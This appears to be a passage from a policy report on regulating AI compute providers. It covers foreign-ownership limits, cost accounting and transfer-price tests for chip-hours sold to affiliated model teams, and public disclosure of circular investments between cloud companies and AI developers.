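Ramzanali's bill would also make it unlawful for a cloud provider to knowingly permit control by a foreign adversary's government, citizens or companies. The adversaries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The ban applies to the combined stakes of any such owners, so three Chinese funds with 9% each would exceed the 25% limit. US law has long capped foreign shareholdings in airlines and broadcasters, and a government committee already reviews foreign purchases of sensitive businesses case by case. Ramzanali prefers a fixed ownership limit for cloud providers, combined with the committee's more flexible definition of control.

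The bill's ownership rule would affect few of today's owners. The best-known foreign investors in frontier AI come from Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states, none of which is on the list of countries it covers. The bill's rule on directors would have more immediate effects, because it requires every director of a covered provider to be a US citizen and applies to providers of any size. Nscale, a British neocloud that supplies Anthropic, would apparently need a board made up entirely of US citizens to keep selling to American customers.

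A listed provider might also struggle to know when it had reached the limit, because shareholders have to file only above 5%. Six investors with 4.9% each would hold 29.4% between them. They would have to report jointly if they were acting together, but a company can seldom prove this.

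## Accounting rules for dealings between affiliated firms

An ownership filing would show that Google Cloud and Google DeepMind have the same parent, but not what DeepMind pays for its TPUs. Google's published accounts don't show this either, because a parent company cancels out sales between its subsidiaries when it combines their results. Some internal dealings have no price at all. For example, if a cloud company's model team is a department rather than a separate company, it can use the company's chips without being billed.

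Accounting separation requires a company to keep separate accounts for each line of business, as if each were its own company. Telephone regulators in America and Europe have imposed it, along with tests for transfer prices, which are the prices affiliated businesses charge each other. American bank regulators have a separate test for dealings between a bank and its affiliates. No regulator yet applies such rules to frontier compute, but the telephone and banking rules are detailed enough to try on a compute provider.

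### Dividing a company on paper

A regulator starts by dividing a company into separate businesses. For telephone companies, the European Commission's *Annexes to C(1998)960* (1998) placed all the equipment that serves a single customer, down to the line card at the exchange, in a "local access network" business with its own costs and capital. For an integrated compute provider, the obvious businesses are designing chips, renting out computing power, developing models and selling applications. Assigning a cost to the wrong business distorts every later figure. If Google counted TPU design as part of model development, for example, an hour on a TPU would look cheaper to provide than it is.

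The US telephone rules are the most explicit about how to divide the costs. Telephone companies sold regulated local service alongside unregulated products, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not want customers of the first to pay for the second. Under the cost-allocation rule published by the FCC (2020), a company assigns each cost directly to one side or the other whenever it can. It groups the remaining common costs into pools of similar items and divides each pool by the best method available:

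1. It analyses where the cost came from. A data centre with a power meter on every rack can split its electricity bill this way.
2. If that is impossible, it links the pool to a cost that it has already divided. Supervisors' pay can follow the pay of the engineers they supervise.
3. If no such link exists, it uses the ratio of all the expenses it has already assigned. With $300 million assigned to renting out chips and $100 million to models, a $20 million head office would cost the first business $15 million and the second $5 million.

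Under a stricter rule for shared telephone plant, the company forecasts the plant's use over three years and divides its cost according to the year in which the unregulated business has its largest share. If a cloud provider followed this rule and its model team expected to use 20% of a shared data centre in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third, the team would bear half the cost from the start. The provider therefore couldn't build space for its model team and have outside customers pay for it until the team needed it.

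Large telephone companies also had to file a manual describing each unregulated activity and how they separated its costs, according to FindLaw. The FCC's *Allocation of Costs* also lists an independent audit and an annual certification as requirements, although in 2000 the FCC let companies replace the audit with a lighter check every two years.

In the EU, a national regulator can impose accounting separation on a telecoms company only after finding, through a formal market analysis, that the company has significant market power. Article 71 of the EU telecoms code, *Obligation of accounting separation*, then lets the regulator require an integrated company to disclose its wholesale prices and internal transfer prices. The regulator can choose the accounting method and demand the underlying records, including records of revenue from third parties.

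Article 74, *Price control and cost accounting obligations*, covers companies that could keep prices excessively high or squeeze rivals' margins. The regulator may tie such a company's prices to its costs, including a reasonable return on investment. The company must prove that its prices reflect its costs, and the regulator can check them using its own cost method. The main cost categories and the rules for allocating costs must be public, and an independent body publishes a compliance statement every year.

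The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 19 September 2005 on accounting separation* describes separate accounts in which each business has a profit and loss statement and a statement of the capital it uses, with charges between businesses itemised. These accounts must add up to the company's ordinary published accounts. This is a strong safeguard, because a provider that moved costs out of its compute business would have to show them in another one.

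The market-power condition would slow any attempt to copy the EU rules for compute. A regulator would first have to define a market for large AI clusters and measure each firm's share of it, and no public figures exist for those shares. The European Commission (2026) has proposed replacing the telecoms code with a new Digital Networks Act, so the EU rules may change.

### What an hour on a chip costs

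Suppose a provider spends $400 million to buy and install 10,000 AI chips, and $60 million a year to run them. If the chips are busy 70% of the time, they run for 61.3 million chip-hours a year, so the running cost is about 98 cents per chip-hour. The rest of the hourly cost depends on how many years the provider expects the chips to last, because it has to spread the $400 million over that period.

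| Useful life | Purchase cost per year | Cost per chip-hour | Cost with a 10% return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $133 million | $3.15 | $3.48 |
| 4 years | $100 million | $2.61 | $2.94 |
| 5 years | $80 million | $2.28 | $2.61 |
| 6 years | $67 million | $2.07 | $2.39 |

The last column assumes that, on average, half the purchase price is still invested in the chips, so a 10% return costs $20 million a year.

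If the provider charges its model team $2.60 an hour, it makes 32 cents an hour if it assumes the chips last five years and loses 55 cents if it assumes three. Charging that price for every hour of the year would produce a $19 million profit or a $34 million loss from the same chips and the same work. The price breaks even at a chip life of about four years before any return on capital, and at five years with the 10% return.

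Companies mostly assume their equipment will last longer than four years. According to the latest annual reports, compiled in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), Amazon uses six years for most servers and five for some, Meta five to 5.5, Alphabet generally six, CoreWeave six, and Microsoft two to six. These figures cover servers and networking equipment in general, because no company reports AI chips separately. Microsoft's range alone would put the cost of an hour of compute between $2.07 and $4.24.

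On 1 January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of equipment life in opposite directions. Amazon cut the estimated life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation and reduced its profit by $1 billion. Meta lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its profit by $2.59 billion.

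Some investors think even five years is too long. Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, believes the chips' economic life is closer to two or three years. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review, Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen them stay in use. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying it, the cost of running it and the cost of capital.

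Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella disagrees with Burry because better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal himself thinks a chip can still work but be economically obsolete, because newer chips do the same work for less. Rental prices for older chips would be useful evidence, but he warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and its prices swing with shortages and gluts.

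A regulator probably shouldn't let the provider choose the asset life, because a longer life raises the profit the provider reports to investors and makes a low transfer price appear to cover cost. Article 74 lets European regulators use their own cost method, and a compute regulator with the same power could set one life for all providers. A more modest approach would be to calculate the cost with both a three-year and a six-year life, and act only if the transfer price is below both figures. In this example, that would catch any price below $2.07, before the cost of capital.

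### Full cost, incremental cost and idle chips

The table shows fully allocated costs, which means every dollar the provider spends is included in the price of some hour. BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, also calls this fully distributed cost. Incremental cost is only the extra spending that a particular service causes. Suppose half of the $60 million running cost is electricity that rises with use. If the model team runs a job on chips that would otherwise be idle, the incremental cost to the provider is about 49 cents an hour.

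Incremental cost depends on the period it covers. If the model team's demand leads the provider to buy another cluster, the cost of the team's hours includes the chips and returns to $2.28 or more. European regulators use long-run incremental cost, which counts the equipment a service requires over time. The choice of period matters less in a shortage, when few hours would otherwise be idle.

The right measure of cost depends on what a regulator is trying to prevent. If the model team pays its incremental cost, the other customers are no worse off than if the team didn't exist, so economists often use incremental cost to test for cross-subsidy. But a rival developer that pays $2.60 an hour can't match the prices of a team that pays 49 cents, however efficient the rival is. A regulator worried about foreclosure would therefore want the provider's team to pay a full share of the chips' cost.

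Falling chip prices make it harder to set prices based on cost. The European Commission recommended valuing equipment at what an efficient company would pay for a modern equivalent today. Suppose a provider buys chips for $400 million, and a year later the same computing power costs $280 million. With a five-year life, the yearly depreciation charge drops from $80 million to $56 million, and the cost of an hour of computing falls to $1.89. If the provider could charge only $1.89 from then on, it would not recover its $400 million. To avoid this, the regulator would have to count the chips' loss of value as a cost too.

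Idle time is the largest cost that doesn't clearly belong to one user. In the example, the chips are idle for 26.3 million hours a year. If the model team reserves 5,000 chips and uses them half the time, while outside customers reserve the other 5,000 and use them 90% of the time, overall use is still 70%. If the provider divides its $140 million yearly cost by hours used, the team pays $50 million. If it divides the cost by chips reserved, the team pays $70 million, or $3.20 for each hour it uses, and an internal price of $2.60 no longer covers the cost. Dividing by chips reserved is better here because the team's booking prevents others from using those chips.

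A training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, while demand for inference rises and falls with the number of users. Training teams usually want the newest chips, and providers can move older ones to inference. A flat yearly charge therefore favours the training team. If the provider instead charged a third of the purchase price in the first year and a fifteenth in the fifth, which is closer to how the chips lose value, an hour would cost $3.15 in the first year and $1.41 in the last. If a team used the cluster only in its first year and paid the flat rate of $2.28, later users would cover the other 87 cents an hour.

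No method can fairly divide the cost of training a model between the products that use it. Google trains Gemini once and puts it in its search engine, its chatbot and its cloud service. The training would cost the same if Google dropped one of them, so no product causes a particular share. A firm can divide the cost in proportion to each product's revenue, but then a product's cost depends on its price, which the regulator is trying to test. Rajgopal points out a similar problem with revenue, because chips generate it jointly with software, data and engineers. He chose Meta for his own calculations partly because its figures are easier to interpret, as it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, whereas Google and Microsoft use their computing power themselves and also rent it out.

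### Testing the internal price

Once a regulator has a cost figure, it needs a rule for the price. The FCC's *Transactions with affiliates* (2018) covers dealings between a telephone company and its affiliates. The company must record services it sells to an affiliate at no less than the higher of fair market value and fully distributed cost, and services it buys from an affiliate at no more than the lower of the two.

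In the compute example, the cloud business takes the place of the telephone company and the model team is the affiliate. If outsiders pay $4 an hour, the minimum internal price is $4, so $2.60 is too low whatever chip life is assumed. If the market price falls to $2.40, then $2.60 is high enough with a five-year life, because it exceeds both the market price and the hourly cost of $2.28. With a three-year life, the minimum is $3.15 and $2.60 is too low. The assumed chip life therefore matters most when there is a glut of compute.

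The FCC simplified the test for companies that sell more than 25% of a service to outsiders. They record the price that outsiders pay and don't have to calculate the cost. The threshold applies to each service separately, so a provider that sold plenty of GPU time but kept nearly all its TPUs for its own models could not use the simpler test for the TPUs.

Outside customers can pay very different prices for the same cloud computing. One might pay the list price of $4, while another pays $1.76 after a 56% discount for a three-year commitment, like the one Google has advertised on some GPUs. An internal price of $2.60 is well below the first price and well above the second. A compute rule would have to compare the model team's price with what an outside customer pays when it commits to a similar volume for a similar time. For the largest clusters, there may be only two or three such customers.

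The FCC requires a valuation only for services worth at least $500,000 a year per affiliate, a threshold that would exempt almost nothing in frontier AI. It also lets a telephone company record services at full cost, with no market comparison, if they come from an affiliate that exists only to serve the group. The 1935 utility Act had a similar at-cost rule. A compute law that carelessly copied the FCC's exception would let a group put its model team's chips in a company with no outside customers and avoid comparison with market prices.

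The paperwork these rules require is ordinary. Under one telephone group's procedure, published by the California utilities regulator (CPUC), the affiliate providing a service calculates the service's full cost, obtains a market valuation, charges the lower figure and keeps the documents for auditors. The FCC's affiliate rule remained in its regulations in early 2026, but since 2008 the agency has excused the largest telephone companies from much of this accounting, partly because price caps had weakened the link between their reported costs and their prices.

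US banking law doesn't require a cost calculation. Section 23B of the Federal Reserve Act, as published in the Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Transactions with Affiliates*, requires a bank to deal with an affiliate on terms at least as favourable to the bank as those in comparable deals with outsiders. If no comparable deal exists, the bank must use the terms it would in good faith offer an outsider. That fallback would be weak for frontier compute because a provider could claim that nobody else buys what its model team buys. The telephone rule is stronger in such cases because full cost still sets a minimum.

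Section 23B is the better model for compute in two other ways. First, it covers a bank's deals with a third party if an affiliate has a financial interest in that party. Under a similar rule, AWS would have to deal with Anthropic on market terms because another Amazon company held shares in Anthropic, and no one would have to prove control. Second, it counts a deal with an outsider as a deal with an affiliate if the affiliate receives the money. For example, a Federal Reserve memo (2021) describes a person who controls both a bank and a car dealership. If the bank lends a customer money to buy a car from the dealership, the loan counts as a loan to the dealership.

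The same reasoning would apply to circular deals. A rule like this could have treated whatever part of Amazon's 2023 investment Anthropic spent on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as money Amazon paid to itself. A regulator could then have asked whether AWS would have sold Anthropic the same capacity at the same price without the investment.

Section 23A, the older provision, limits the size of a bank's dealings with its affiliates. Loans, guarantees, asset purchases and similar deals with one affiliate may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, and those with all affiliates together may not exceed 20%. A bank that lends an affiliate $100 million against equipment or leases needs collateral worth more than the loan, up to $130 million. Congress wrote the section to stop affiliates from misusing a bank's resources and benefiting from its federal backing. Cloud companies have no insured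 deposits, so the case for copying the caps is weak, and a 10% limit on chips for a provider's own model team would in practice break up Google.

### Counting costs to decide which models a law covers

Some AI laws apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of money or computing power to develop, and these laws need accounting rules too. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for such counts:

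1. Count all the technical costs and compute that went into the final system, including data preparation and any model that taught it.
2. Leave out the cost of free, open resources that already existed.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing abuse images from training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
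6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one is enough.
7. Update the thresholds and the rules regularly.

The first principle is meant to close what Casper and colleagues call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the output of an expensive one. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model excluded the cost of the model it was distilled from. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending rules that would allow this. They also suggest counting open resources that the developer released shortly before the project, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free.

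These principles would produce the wrong accounts for a competition regulator. A chip-hour spent on safety testing costs the provider as much as any other, so a regulator looking for a cross-subsidy has to count it. The principles also leave out staff and hardware purchases, which are among a compute provider's main costs. They apply to a single model, while accounting separation covers a whole business for a year.

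But a cost threshold raises the same transfer-price problem. Suppose an integrated company uses 40 million chip-hours to develop a model. The model costs $91 million at $2.28 an hour, $104 million at $2.60 and $126 million at $3.15. If a law applied above $100 million, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the company could avoid it by choosing a longer accounting life for its chips. The amount of computation is the same at any price, which is a good reason for a separate compute threshold. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later helps several models, and they rely on the itemised reports to reveal them.

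### Arbitrary figures and padded costs

The example largely supports the common objection that cost accounting gives arbitrary results. The calculated cost of an hour on the same machine ranges from 49 cents to more than $4, depending on the assumed life of the chips, the treatment of idle time and the choice between full and incremental cost, and a provider with good accountants could defend most figures in that range.

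The damage is smaller if the regulator sets the method before seeing the results and makes the company keep to it. Some of the worst behaviour would be visible without allocating costs at all. If a provider charges its own team $2.60 and a rival developer $4 for the same chips on the same terms, the prices alone show unequal treatment. A regulator needs full cost accounts mainly when no outsider buys a similar service, or when it suspects the provider is funding its model business at a loss.

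Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, are more optimistic. They want state utility commissions to oversee cloud providers and enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and interoperability. They cite railways, where standard accounts and open rate schedules helped end secret rebates of up to 50%. They also argue that computing power is easy to measure and meter. Hours of use are easy to meter, but an hour on a new TPU is a different product from an hour on a four-year-old GPU, and metering does not determine who should pay for idle machines.

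A second objection applies when a regulator uses the accounts to set prices. Utility commissions usually let a company recover its costs and earn a return on its assets, known as the rate base. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that such a company will choose equipment-heavy solutions over cheaper ones, a tendency now known as the Averch-Johnson effect. If a provider can raise money at 7% and the regulator allows a 10% return, every extra $100 million of equipment earns its shareholders $3 million a year, even if the equipment does little useful work. The provider could buy 10,000 chips when it needs only 8,000 and recover the cost from its customers.

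The evidence from electricity is suggestive. According to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), household prices at investor-owned American utilities rose from 8.53 to 16.50 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2000 and 2024, and publicly owned utilities were cheaper in every one of those years. Researchers still debate whether the Averch-Johnson effect is the reason, and the two kinds of utility also differ in other ways, such as how cheaply they can borrow.

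The effect comes from setting prices by cost, not from requiring separate accounts. A regulator that sets prices can exclude unnecessary equipment from the costs it counts, and the European Commission suggested identifying that equipment with an engineering model of an efficient network. This is harder for AI because nobody knows how many spare chips a provider should hold when demand may triple in a year or collapse.

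Using one set of accounts for two purposes would also discourage misreporting. A provider has a reason to report low costs if it wants to pass a cross-subsidy test, and high costs if its prices to rivals depend on them. If the same figure set both the minimum price for the provider's own team and the maximum price for rivals, misstating costs in either direction would hurt the provider on one of the two prices. The drawback is that prices to rivals would then be regulated, with all the problems that price controls bring in a fast-changing market.

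### Trade secrets and auditors

Detailed accounts would contain information that competitors want. The cost of a chip-hour can reveal how large a discount a provider gets from Nvidia and how often its machines are idle, and the number of chip-hours a model team uses shows roughly when it is training a large model. Casper and colleagues also mention the security risk of giving regulators sensitive data.

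In the EU, national regulators consult the companies and decide which figures are confidential, but the European Commission recommended that companies should not be able to keep their allocation rules, accounting policies or auditor's opinion secret. A compute regulator could go further and keep all the figures to itself, but outsiders would then have to trust its judgement. Rival developers, who are often best placed to notice that a reported cost makes no sense, would not see the figures.

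By the FCC's estimate, reporting took the telephone companies little time. In 2000 it estimated that 18 companies would spend 600 hours each per year on cost allocation, and that 20 companies would spend 24 hours each on the affiliate rules. Those hours exclude the regulator's own work, and the companies already had accounting systems that had followed FCC rules for decades. Cloud providers would have to start from records designed for other purposes. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* explains that even in the providers' ordinary accounts, investors cannot tell how much depreciation is in each line of expenses.

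Finding auditors may be the harder problem. The European Commission allowed only regulators with suitably qualified staff to check the accounts themselves. Even the CMA, which can legally demand documents, could not always isolate public cloud profits. Checking an internal price for AI chips would mean reading the logs that record which team reserved which machines. Few accountants have done that, and most of the people with that experience work for the companies the regulator would be auditing.

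## Public disclosure of prices, commitments and revenue from related firms

Separate accounts help a regulator that can demand them and has the staff to check them. Investors, lenders and rival developers see none of the figures unless a rule also requires companies to publish some of them.

Published figures let outsiders protect themselves. A lender who knows that one customer provides half of a neocloud's sales can lend less or charge more without waiting for an official to act. But competitors can read the figures too, so the figures have to be few and fairly general. A confidential report to a regulator can include whole contracts, customers' names and the price of each cluster, which the regulator can use to look for unequal treatment or to work out who would lose money if a large developer failed.

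A rule can combine confidential reporting with public disclosure. Large American hedge fund managers report on their borrowing and trading partners to the SEC in a confidential filing called Form PF, and the SEC publishes only industry totals. The FTC once did something similar when it published anonymised findings from the cloud partnerships' confidential contracts.

### What listed companies must already publish

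American companies follow accounting standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that the SEC recognises. The SEC's own Regulation S-K governs much of the rest of an annual report, such as the description of risks.

| Subject | What a company must report | What it can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of business | Revenue, main expenses and profit of each segment, as its managers divide the business | How much of a segment's revenue comes from AI developers |
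| Large customers | Revenue from any customer that provides 10% or more of the company's total | The customer's name |
| Related parties | Material dealings with affiliates, large voting shareholders and companies it significantly influences | Dealings with a company in which it holds only non-voting shares or notes |
| Payments to customers | A deduction from revenue for cash, shares or warrants given to a customer | Money paid at a fair price for the customer's own shares |
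| Vehicles it does not consolidate | Its involvement and the most it could lose | The vehicle's full accounts |
| Purchase commitments | As a buyer, its material long-term commitments; as a seller, the total value of undelivered contracts | As a seller, which customers signed the contracts |

The 10% test for large customers rarely affects the biggest companies because it compares one customer's spending with the whole company's revenue. Amazon's sales in 2025 were about $717 billion, so a customer would have had to spend about $72 billion, more than half of AWS's revenue of about $129 billion, before Amazon had to report it. Anthropic's computing bill from all its suppliers was $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Amazon tells investors that it sells cloud services to Anthropic, but the test doesn't require it to disclose how much.

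Before its 2025 initial public offering, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of its revenue in one quarter of 2025. A direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for another company, so Nvidia's figures don't show who the chips were ultimately for.

The related-party rule depends on influence, which accountants normally presume when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, so Anthropic is probably not its related party for accounting purposes. Microsoft has accounted for OpenAI as a company it significantly influences, so the rule applies to their dealings, but only to those material to Microsoft. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, notes that Microsoft does not break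 down Azure revenue by its relationship with the customer. In January 2026 Microsoft voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of undelivered commercial contracts.

Item 404 of Regulation S-K has a lower threshold of $120,000, but it covers dealings with directors, executives, their close relatives and holders of more than 5% of a company's voting shares. It is meant to expose insiders who might exploit the company, and a start-up that the company has invested in is not normally an insider. Cross-investment alone does not settle whether Item 404 applies, according to *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) by the Boston law firm Gesmer Updegrove. The firm also discusses two broader rules, Item 105, which requires a company to describe its material risks, and Item 303, which requires its managers to discuss known trends and commitments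 reasonably likely to affect its results. Both could cover dependence on customers that the company funds, but they leave managers to judge how much detail investors need.

The rules on payments to customers are stricter. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants, or rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. If a chip order worth 100 comes with warrants worth 15, the supplier generally records revenue of 85. According to Mondaq's *New Guidance For Share-Based Compensation Performance Conditions*, for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, suppliers must estimate how many such rights customers will fail to earn, instead of adjusting the figures as the rights lapse.

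A supplier that buys shares in its customer deducts nothing from its revenue if it pays a fair price. If it pays 10 for shares worth 7, the extra 3 is effectively a discount to the customer and should reduce the supplier's revenue. Outsiders can seldom check what a private developer's shares are worth, but if independent investors pay the same price in the same funding round, that is good evidence that the price is fair.

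### A circular deal in two sets of accounts

Suppose a cloud provider invests 10 in a developer, which spends 8 of it on the provider's cloud service. The service costs the provider 5 to supply, and the developer has no other customers or costs.

| | Provider | Developer | If they were one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cash −10, shares +10 | Cash +10, share capital +10 | No effect |
| Cloud service | Revenue 8, cost 5 | Cost 8 | Cost 5 |
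| Profit or loss | +3 | −8 | −5 |
| Change in cash | −7 | +2 | −5 |

Both companies' accounts are correct, because the provider delivered a service and the developer paid for it. But together they have spent 5 and earned nothing from anyone else. If the provider controlled the developer, the revenue of 8 would cancel out in the group's accounts. The provider can report that revenue because its stake is too small to give it control.

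A provider can invest cloud credits in a developer instead of cash. It records the shares it receives and an obligation to supply the service, then books revenue as the developer uses the credits. Lee writes that a significant portion of Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI reportedly took this form.

The size and type of the stake also affect the provider's profit. With 25% of the votes, the provider would normally record a quarter of the developer's loss, or 2, and its profit would fall from 3 to 1. With non-voting shares, it would normally record none of the loss.

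A later funding round can then add profit. Suppose a new investor buys shares in the developer at 50% more than the provider paid. Under the method companies commonly use for private shares, the provider raises the value of its stake from 10 to 15 and books a gain of 5. Its profit before tax is now 8, although it has received no more cash. If the next investor pays less, the provider has to book a loss.

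Amazon's gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 was of this kind. It was more than twice the $8 billion that FTC staff had counted as Amazon's total investment a year earlier. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) puts Alphabet's "similar unrealized gains" at roughly $28.7 billion. Alphabet also owned shares in SpaceX and other private companies, so some of that amount may not come from Anthropic.

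Companies report these gains below operating profit, so the gains don't inflate cloud revenue or margins. But they do raise net income and earnings per share, which many investors use to value a company. Lee argues that the cloud revenue in such a loop also supports the provider's share price, which then helps justify the next investment.

### The reply that the demand is real

Nvidia has answered these criticisms most fully, because it invests in the neoclouds that buy its chips. In November 2025 it sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo, summarised in Portfolio's Hungarian article *Két neves befektető szerint ijesztő párhuzamok vannak* (2025). Nvidia denied investing in customers or lending to them to inflate its revenue, and called its reporting complete and transparent. Critics had compared it to Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent loss-making customers money to buy its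 equipment around 2000 and lost billions when they could not repay. Nvidia replied that such loans run for years, whereas its own customers pay in 53 days on average.

That addresses the comparison with Lucent's loans but not the concern about shareholdings. In the ledger above, the developer could pay its bill of 8 the day it arrives because the provider has already given it the money.

*Nvidia's Latest $2 Billion Deal* (Duprey, 2025) reports that Nvidia also says demand from the largest cloud companies is genuine. Even Michael Burry, who thinks companies are building far too many data centres, told his readers he was not accusing Nvidia of being another Enron, the energy company that hid its debts. He compared it to Cisco, which sold real equipment to real customers in the late 1990s until demand collapsed. Lee also accepts that demand for AI computing is genuine.

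The figures for Anthropic support this view so far. AWS had 26% of a $168 billion cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, or about $44 billion. Anthropic's computing bill averaged about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. Even if all of that had gone to AWS, it would have been about a tenth of AWS's sales. Anthropic was also already earning more than enough from its customers to cover the bill.

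The other part of the reply is that companies already report these deals. An analyst quoted in the Brazilian article *Nvidia nega boato sobre 'maior fraude contábil da história da tecnologia'* (Exame, 2025) called the arrangements unhealthy but legal, and said that many investors choose to ignore them. Gesmer Updegrove likewise sees nothing inherently improper in a company investing in its customer. But a company can report a deal without reporting how much revenue it produces. Even the existence of a deal can be hard to confirm from both sides, as Cape Fear Advisors found when it checked Anthropic's ties.

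### Proposals to report funded demand

Lee wants the SEC to make cloud providers publish the percentage of their cloud revenue that comes from companies in which they hold shares, debt or convertible notes. She thinks the SEC could do this by changing Regulation S-K, without new legislation.

The percentage would be easy to calculate and hard to dispute, since a provider knows whom it bills and whom it has invested in. But on its own, it could understate or overstate how much the provider's revenue depends on its investments. Suppose a provider's cloud revenue rises from 100 to 130, while its revenue from funded developers rises from 3 to 18. Those developers account for only 14% of revenue but half of the growth. Conversely, a funded developer may pay its bills entirely out of sales to its own customers. A provider would therefore also need to publish the previous year's figure and the cash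 and credits that it invested in funded developers during the year.

Lee's definition also leaves out guarantees. A supplier that guarantees a developer's lease supports the developer's purchases as much as a shareholder does, even though it may own no shares in the developer. Her rule covers only cloud providers, although she describes Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave as part of the same pattern. Extending the rule to chip makers and guarantees would add little paperwork.

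She also proposes that the US Commerce Department, which subsidises chip factories, pay for independent checks of projected demand for computing power before committing public money. Under another of her proposals, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that looks for risks outside ordinary banking, would test how one company's failure would affect the others. Any consultant would find it difficult to check a forecast of AI demand several years ahead. The stress test is more practical because it needs only the contracts between the companies, which the authorities could collect in confidence.

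The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, would restrict the financing itself. In *Corporate Power*, part of its policy guide on data centres, it asks federal policymakers to prohibit listed companies from using special-purpose vehicles to hide data-centre investments, or else investigate the terms fully. It also suggests warning letters and subpoenas about circular deals. A ban would have to define what counts as hiding. Meta has already disclosed its 20% share of the Hyperion venture and the guarantee it gave, so it could argue that it hid nothing. A duty to publish the vehicle's debts, tenants and guarantors would avoid that argument.

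Sharma thinks antitrust authorities should make companies unwind the shareholdings, because the links could cause one company's failure to spread to others. He relies on Guideline 11 of the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, which covers minority stakes. Disclosure would help the authorities decide which stakes matter, but it would not remove the risk of failures spreading.

### What the authorities have done

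The SEC has so far relied on its existing rules. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, according to CNA's *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. In The National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026), lawyers at Bracewell then advised companies that invest in their own customers to check whether they had explained the substance of those arrangements.

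In November the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's accounting is focus of US SEC investigation, sources say* (2026). Reporters could not establish which accounting issues it was examining, and many such inquiries end without a case. Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia* reports that the investigation also covers whether Nvidia misled investors about its business in Asia. The investigation may therefore have little to do with circular deals. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that month that the company would be far more selective about financing the industry.

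The SEC's proposed rule changes would mostly reduce disclosure. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments on revising Regulation S-K so that companies would not have to disclose immaterial information, according to Mondaq's *Need To Know For 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *Q2 2026 Accounting Advisory Guide* (2026) reports that the agency proposed making quarterly reports optional in May. Under that proposal, a company with a first-quarter gain like Amazon's could wait until its half-year report to account for it formally, although it could still mention the gain in an earnings release.

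FASB's investor advisers discussed the "circular nature" of AI transactions in November 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026), and data-centre financing the following May. Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 19 Meeting* reports that in August 2026 the board discussed the related problem of negative revenue, which arises when a supplier gives a customer more than the customer has paid, and decided not to start a project on it for now.

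Congress may apply more pressure, because incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies and Nvidia (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

In July 2026 the Bank of England said that a lack of transparency about how AI companies borrowed could worsen a financial crisis, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Its November report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and put the largest cloud companies' financial exposure above $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank thought stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another, although the recent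 fall in technology shares had done limited damage elsewhere.

Financial trouble spreads more easily when lenders can't tell which companies are affected. Suppose one of five data-centre companies depends on a developer that has just run out of money. Lenders who know which one it is can stop lending to that company. If they don't know, they may charge all five higher interest, and a sound company could fail because it cannot renew its loans.

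### Publishing prices

Cloud companies already publish list prices, but large customers negotiate discounts in private. Nie and colleagues want public price schedules like those American railways once had. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish their rates and charge every customer the published rate. Secret rebates to large customers continued until the Elkins Act of 1903 made customers who accepted them liable as well.

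Railways supported the 1903 Elkins Act because it gave them a reason to refuse large customers' demands for discounts. Public prices can therefore protect small customers, but they can also shield sellers from competition. In 1980 Congress allowed railways to sign confidential contracts. In 1996 the FCC decided that long-distance telephone companies should stop filing their price lists, partly because the lists made it easier to coordinate prices.

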